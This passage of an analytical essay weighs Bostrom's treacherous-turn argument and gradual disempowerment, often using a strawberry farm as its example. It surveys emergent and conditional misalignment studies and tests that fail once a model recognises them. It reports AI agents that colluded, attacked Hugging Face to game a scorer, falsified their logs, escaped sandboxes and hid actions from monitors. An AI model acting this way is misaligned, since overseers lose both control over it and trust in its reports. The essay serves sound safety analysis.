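Their claims that advances in AI are confined to narrow tasks and that the strongest chess player is a human team with computers are now out of date. Their demand for evidence is still fair. But in the gradual version of the argument, the danger they call real contributes to the one they call imagined, because machines that take over people's jobs also get the access and responsibility that a misaligned system would need to do harm.

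Experiments since 2025 have begun to supply the kind of evidence they asked for. That year Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave in many other ways, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't warn them. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

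Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors in a data set.

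Other groups have found the effect in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it covers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised one Meta Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that an affected model may answer some test questions badly and others normally.

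These results count against the hope that errors in training will stay small and confined to the tasks where they arose. They don't show that the models acquired a lasting goal, since a model can advise someone to rob a bank without planning to do it. The training data was also mostly artificial. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, although they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

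### Repairs that may not hold

Wang and colleagues found that the model trained on insecure code stopped misbehaving in their tests after further training on only 200 harmless examples. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The Llama experiment used a similar method to push the model towards honesty, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

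In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful about such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. Even models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained reminders of coding.

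In another experiment, they trained models on recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The models in these experiments had learned to behave differently in different contexts, and the standard questions covered only some of those contexts. A developer could therefore release a misaligned model in good faith after it had passed every test. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the models were hiding anything.

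### What a clean record is evidence for

In Bostrom's story, people look at falling accident rates and conclude that smarter AI is safer. This is true of driverless trucks, because driving into oncoming traffic is a mistake and a more capable truck makes fewer mistakes. But accident rates measure competence, and they are little help in predicting what harm a system might choose to cause once it can choose.

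The difference comes down to how much a good record should change anyone's mind. If H is the hypothesis that a system has hidden harmful aims, then after a series of clean tests

odds of H = earlier odds of H × P(clean tests | H) / P(clean tests | not H)

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having hidden aims before it is tested, and a system without hidden aims always passes. Suppose also that a system with hidden aims misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it believes are real. The table shows how passing 50 tests would affect the 10% estimate.

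| Ability to recognise tests | Chance of passing all 50 | Probability of hidden aims after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Recognises nine in ten | 61% | 6.3% |
| Recognises all of them | 100% | 10% |

Fifty clean tests are excellent evidence of how a system will behave in use if it can't detect that it is being tested. If it can always detect this, the tests are worthless, however many are run. A strawberry-picking robot can't distinguish a trial from ordinary work, so the rate at which it bruises fruit in a trial is a fair guide to its rate on a similar farm.

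Bostrom also describes less obvious treacherous turns. An AI that expected engineers to give its successor a similar goal might malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads them to a reassuring but false conclusion. An AI might also have nothing to hide at first. One with the goal of making its sponsor happy would be helpful and make money until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Similarly, a farm system told to reduce reported accidents might begin by slowing the robots down near people, and later discover that it could edit the reports. Even a perfect reading of its earlier intentions would have found nothing wrong, because it hadn't yet thought of editing the reports.

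Danaher sees a serious problem with accepting all this. If good behaviour is always compatible with a treacherous turn, no amount of it could ever rule one out, and an existing AI might already be waiting to make one. He suspects that Bostrom would want to discount the possibility after enough reassuring evidence, but finds no such qualification in the chapter. The table suggests a partial answer. Good behaviour stops being evidence only once a system can recognise its tests and gain by passing them, and people can check whether it has reached that stage.

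### How to tell the two cases apart

Researchers could put a system in situations that look real and unobserved, and see whether it behaves differently. This becomes harder as systems get better at spotting tests. They could also look inside the network. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' answers did. But Wang's team had caused that misalignment themselves, and the method might not work for a kind nobody has seen before.

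Gradual progress could also help. A system only just clever enough to deceive people should often do it badly, so if capability rises in small steps, clumsy attempts should come before skilful ones. Finding clumsy attempts would be a warning, and a long period without any would be some evidence that a system isn't inclined to deceive. This reasoning fails if the ability to deceive appears suddenly, or if developers train away the clumsy attempts but not the inclination.

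AI agents have sometimes acted against their users' intentions, though clumsily. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 lists 44 incidents in which agents from major developers did so deliberately. Some faked results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. The researchers would try to establish whether an agent meant to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances.

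### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months after that report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

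Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

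The incident weakens two of the objections to Bostrom's argument. The agents had at least part of the insight that Chiang says such systems lack, since they knew they were overstepping and went ahead anyway. They also didn't need a drive to dominate to behave this way. Their main goal, passing a test, was bounded, but allies, information and concealment were all useful for reaching it, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. This shows that limiting an agent's goal does not limit the means it uses. The agents were also not the weak pseudo-agents Grace describes, because they looked hard for new routes to their goal.

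The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves fits the theory less well. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risks. Bostrom allows that an AI could accept its own end because another will carry on with the same goal, but the agents may have been imitating how people behave in a team.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. That operation could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually gain control of AI development. A commenter on her post suggests instead that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task.

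The milder reading explains most of what happened, since the agents took on their large projects to get passing scores, and Cotra herself says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. But it doesn't explain why, as she also reports, agents often helped their peers or the "swarm" when this did nothing for their own task. The milder reading also isn't very reassuring, because Bostrom's argument is also about systems that try very hard to complete a task. To be as dangerous as the systems he describes, the agents would also need a goal that lasts beyond the test and enough power to survive being found out.

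The investigation also shows how hard it is to establish a motive. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account, which was that the agents wanted the answers. Cotra assumed the same until she saw that they already had a way to work the answers out. The break-in was compatible with either motive, and the investigators needed the agents' messages and written reasoning to tell which was right. There was far too much of this material for the three investigators to read, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

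### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after the attack. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed its authority or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, both of which are relevant to what happened at Hugging Face.

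"Low" was higher than an earlier rating of "very low". In the system card for two other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on more than good behaviour in tests. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, and so would struggle to carry out a hidden plan. It also draws on experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and expects monitoring to limit the harm if it is wrong about the rest. The claim about covert abilities is the most useful reply to the treacherous turn, because a system that can't deceive its testers gains nothing by trying. But the claim gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than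 it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic is also rating its own product. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises an earlier card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its reassurances go beyond the evidence. The same caution applies to the Opus 5.5 audit, which is good evidence that the model oversteps less often in the situations Anthropic thought of. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of misbehaviour by working on it. But the audit is weaker evidence about rare situations, as the fishing trip shows.

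### On a strawberry farm

Very little of this applies to today's picking robots. They have bounded goals and can't plan, deceive anyone or recognise a test. They can do only the ordinary harm of machinery, which growers can measure and engineers can reduce. Making these robots smarter probably does make them safer.

A robot that runs on a general policy is a slightly different case, because part of the policy is a language model. But the experiments on emergent misalignment measured written answers, so they don't show whether bad training data would make a robot arm do anything worse than pick up objects badly. The closest parallel may be the labels that π0.7's makers attach to poor recordings. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which the training prompt presents bad behaviour as acceptable so that the model won't adopt it generally. This worked on standard questions, but prompts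 that resembled the training prompt could bring the behaviour back. A robot with π0.7's design might likewise return to clumsy, though hardly malicious, habits if a prompt resembled the labels on its worst recordings.

The findings apply best to a language model that manages the harvest. A supplier might train it on farm records in which some managers had quietly under-reported working hours. Like the insecure code, those records would show someone doing a routine job dishonestly without comment. If they were diluted with honest records, the model might pass a general audit but misbehave when the subject is timesheets. Or the grower might demand 5,000 trays by Friday from a field with enough ripe fruit for 3,000, and judge the result by the packing shed's scales. An agent like those in the OpenAI test might then look for ways to influence the scales. These scenarios are guesses, but each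 requires only an ordinary grower and a system similar to present ones.

Neither example endangers humanity. Grace argues that even a misaligned system somewhat cleverer than any person wouldn't have much power by itself. Like Chollet, she thinks people owe most of their power to the society around them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI's earnings would also normally go to its owners, so it couldn't easily build up a fortune. She concludes that AI around the human level would probably not destroy the world immediately or gather power as easily as people imagine.

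Her argument, like his, works best against a single machine. She accepts that AI systems may be better than people at sharing information and coordinating, and the 1,200 agents did both without permission. But they had no money, legal rights or control over anything physical. A system that ran thousands of farms could have all of these except legal rights, because its customers would have to give it bank accounts, contracts and robots to do its job.

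## Whether people would keep control or stop in time

The customers who give a farm system its bank accounts and contracts can also take them back. According to the last premise, they won't do this in time, because they either miss the danger or see it and fail to stop. Stopping is especially hard if, as one form of the danger premise holds, no AI system turns hostile, because people would then never see an attack that showed it was time to stop.

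### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also can't run without people. A government needs workers it can tax, citizens who obey most laws without being forced, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need staff, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

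Once machines do the work, companies can manage without staff, and governments can tax profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. Oil states still need people as police and officials, but AI could do those jobs too.

Competition would push people out of their positions. A company that insists on human oversight is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. This can start even before the machines are ready, because people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over.

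Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes that could occur even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

### A strawberry region

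A hypothetical region has 10,000 acres of strawberries. At roughly the yields and prices in Agriculture in the Classroom's teaching sheet, its farms sell $530 million of fruit a year and pay $250 million in wages. The other figures in this example are invented. The regional government taxes wages and profits at 20%, and fruit prices stay the same.

| Stage | Wages | Farm profits | Tax revenue | Share of tax from wages |
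|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $250m | $50m | $60m | 83% |
| Robots replace the pickers | $60m | $200m | $52m | 23% |
| AI replaces the managers | $10m | $260m | $54m | 4% |

The pickers used to be able to ruin a grower with a short strike, because ripe strawberries rot within days. They lose that power when they lose their jobs. The managers lose their jobs next. The government still collects almost as much revenue as before, but nearly all of it now comes from a few farm businesses. If those businesses want water that the towns also need, the government has a strong financial reason to let them have it.

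The government could tax the farms more heavily and pay every resident an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem instead of solving it, because the residents would then depend for money on a government that used to depend on them.

A grower who wanted to keep human pickers would probably fail. Average profit today is $5,000 an acre. If the automated farms used some of their savings to cut prices by 10%, this grower's sales would fall by about $5,300 an acre, turning the profit into a loss. The region could require every farm to employ people, but supermarkets might then buy their strawberries elsewhere.

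Owners face less competitive pressure to give up the final say over rare decisions, such as sales contracts, because keeping it is only a small disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-run businesses will become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee properly. That is already easy to imagine in financial trading, but harder to imagine on a farm that plants once a year.

### Votes, shares and helpful machines

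*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends the "A-corp", a kind of company with a human owner through which AI agents would do business. To the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, it replies that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, and that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. The owner would also have a reason to stop the AI from spending the company's money on its own aims.

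Citizens can keep political power even when the state depends less on their work. Pensioners do little paid work and have a lot of political influence, and Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil. But pensioners live among working taxpayers, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. These examples show that good institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states could stop depending on citizens in several ways at once, including as soldiers and officials, which no country has experienced.

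A strawberry picker who owns shares in the robots could do well after losing the job to them, but one without shares would need government help. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may stay wealthy through investments or a basic income, but they expect people's relative influence to shrink as the economy grows. This doesn't follow if people own all the AI businesses, because their wealth would then grow with the economy. In that case, people would lose influence only if AI systems controlled the spending in practice, even though people legally owned the businesses.

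AI might also strengthen the people who use it. A resident could ask a language model to explain the water deal, draft an objection and find neighbours who agree. But the farm businesses could afford far more of the same help, so AI might not change who wins. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that institutions as a whole can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions.

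*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how this drift might begin. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. These teams could take over the market if their work costs less than unaided work, even if it reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from human values even though every team had a person in it. The study also notes that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself, as when a grower takes good advice about mildew.

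### How anyone would know

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because it could happen in a country that stays rich and holds regular elections. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the economy might look healthy by the usual measures. They suggest new ones, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they had lost anything by doing so. A more useful measure in the strawberry region would be how often the government sides with the farms against a clear majority of residents. If wages almost disappeared and that number didn't rise, there would be good reason to doubt the theory.

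*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a second condition. It uses a hypothetical score from 0 to 1 for people's effective influence. A low score describes only the present, so for disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that might happen. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a burden and hand more decisions to AI. People get out of practice, and eventually they can't challenge the decisions even if they want to. This chain of claims isn't backed by measurements, but the loss of skill is believable. After twenty years of automated harvests, hardly anyone in the region would know how to run one. The government could guard against this by having a few farms harvest under human managers every year.

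Jedlička raises a different objection, that the people in these scenarios are passive. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that automation has repeatedly provoked. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI now threatens the jobs of many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control unlikely.

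Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run police could predict and prevent unrest. But pickers would protest when the first robots arrived, probably long before a government had such police. Still, Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it. He makes a good case that people would fight over AI, but not that those resisting it would win.

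### Small steps and stopping points

The fact that each step towards automation is small and sensible doesn't imply that people will never find a reason to stop. Arguing that it does is a slippery slope argument. A grower who lets a robot choose which berries to pick hasn't agreed to let it choose the crop. Even if each of twenty steps had a 95% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all twenty would be only about 36% (0.95²⁰).

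That calculation would be too optimistic if the same pressure, such as competition, pushed people through every step. Each company might want everyone to stop, but lose customers and investors if it stopped alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says both companies and countries are in this position. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together, because none exist yet.

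Unclear thresholds are a weaker reason to expect that people won't stop in time. Speed limits work even though no exact speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving, because a government picks a number and enforces it. An unclear threshold is a bigger problem when nobody has the authority to set a limit, since every company can then argue that the dangerous point is still some way ahead.

Late warnings are a more serious problem. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and it takes a year to turn a clear warning into a law. By the time the law applies, AI can complete tasks eight times as long as when the warning came. A treacherous turn is the extreme case, in which the warning comes when the system is already strong enough to take control.

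### What companies and governments did in 2026

Competition has affected at least one AI company's policy on pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

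OpenAI has paused training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company halted frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning aimed at new products. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

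Outsiders could only partly check this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

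According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump did not endorse it, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and has no legal force.

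Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He still thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants a law to slow development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company is moving more than a hundred employees to work such as safety and monitoring, and that smaller research runs continue.

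It is hard to say how much this slows Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold speed-up in September, though it and METR may have measured different things. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule. The blog accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

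Governments have done less than the companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The year's events count against the idea that nobody would notice the danger in time. They also show that companies can stop briefly to fix a particular problem, but nobody has yet shown that the industry can stop for years, or when the problem has no quick fix.

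### Where to draw the line

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit the speed of development. The government could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

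A waiting period slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 90 days, and each generation needs the previous one's help from the start. A 14-day wait would stretch this to 104 days, while a 90-day wait would halve the pace. If AI later cut the time per generation to two weeks, a 90-day wait would make progress about seven times slower. The wait would also set a lower limit on what Toby Ord calls the generation time, which would prevent the runaway growth that requires this time to shrink towards zero. A company could partly get round the rule by using its older models for research during the wait.

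OpenAI wants limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company would relax the limits as safety and human abilities improve, and that it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

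perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to check, but it doesn't directly measure danger. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity.

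Another approach is to ban general or autonomous systems but allow narrow ones. This seems ideal for farming, since a strawberry-picking robot doesn't need to know contract law or have access to a bank account.

| Proposed line | Today's picking robots | A system that runs the farm for profit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Allowed | Allowed if its model is below the threshold | Finding a measure that tracks danger |
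| Ban on general models | Unclear, because some contain parts of one | Banned | Narrow products increasingly rely on general models |
| Ban on open-ended autonomy | Allowed | Banned | A customer can widen the instructions later |

The apple robot already finds fruit with a general vision model, so a strict ban on generality would affect machines nobody fears. A ban on autonomy targets the danger better but would be hard to enforce on thousands of farms. A capability threshold is the most practical of the three, because it applies only to the few companies that train the largest models. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, has written that Amodei's plan would impose costs that only big companies can absorb. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary custom models would answer much of this objection, though small models can be risky too.

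None of these lines would reliably prevent gradual disempowerment. Models below the capability threshold, or a collection of narrow machines, might still be able to replace the region's pickers and managers. Preventing disempowerment would take rules about who owns the machines, which decisions people must make and how the government raises its money.

National limits may also be too weak to prevent the more dramatic danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't lead China by that much, so he thinks it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China was determined to race. Amodei expects less from a deal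 and worries more about losing the lead. Much of their dispute comes from disagreement about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe.

### Unemployment as a brake

Mass unemployment might move politicians to act on AI even if warnings don't. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents*, an article in the journal Philosophy of AI, that rapid job losses could build support for an international ban on advanced AI research, in which case automation would end up slowing itself.

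Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested using AI accidents as warning shots to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. The events of 2026 support the first point. OpenAI found and repaired the flaws behind its September incident and was training again in 11 days, and no law followed.

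Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. In their account, workers who lose their jobs see no point in retraining, because AI may take the next job too. Unions organise across borders, small businesses facing ruin join them, and together they demand that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment. The freeze also protects humanity from superintelligence, even if few of its supporters intended that.

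The plan works only if the job losses are sudden. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that slow automation gives workers time to find other jobs, lets governments calm them with small concessions, and leads people to blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. This is a serious limitation for the gradual argument, because if robots replaced strawberry pickers farm by farm over twenty years, there might never be a season when enough of them lost their jobs at once. So far, the shock hasn't come. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), find a large gap in one group, 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, whose employment is 19% below that of their peers.

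Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that campaigners might do better to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. They argue in its defence that society already lets companies replace workers with machines. But these campaigners would want the hardship itself, whereas a company that buys a robot wants to cut its costs. In their published article, they also acknowledge that the plan might fail if the public found out about it.

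The backlash could also come too late, since a model can be dangerous before many businesses use it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying unless companies keep releasing profitable products, so widespread automation should come first. That is less convincing now that Anthropic has raised about $81 billion in its November stock-market listing, because companies with that much money can develop AI well beyond what they sell. Axios also reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

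Angry workers might also oppose the machines that replace them rather than the research that leads to superintelligence. The Swing rioters broke threshing machines because the machines took their work, and strawberry pickers would have the same reason to demand a ban on harvesting robots. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves think a ban on using AI would probably not stop research into more powerful systems. To slow that research, farm unions would have to campaign against training runs in data centres, which threaten their members' jobs much less directly than harvesting robots do.
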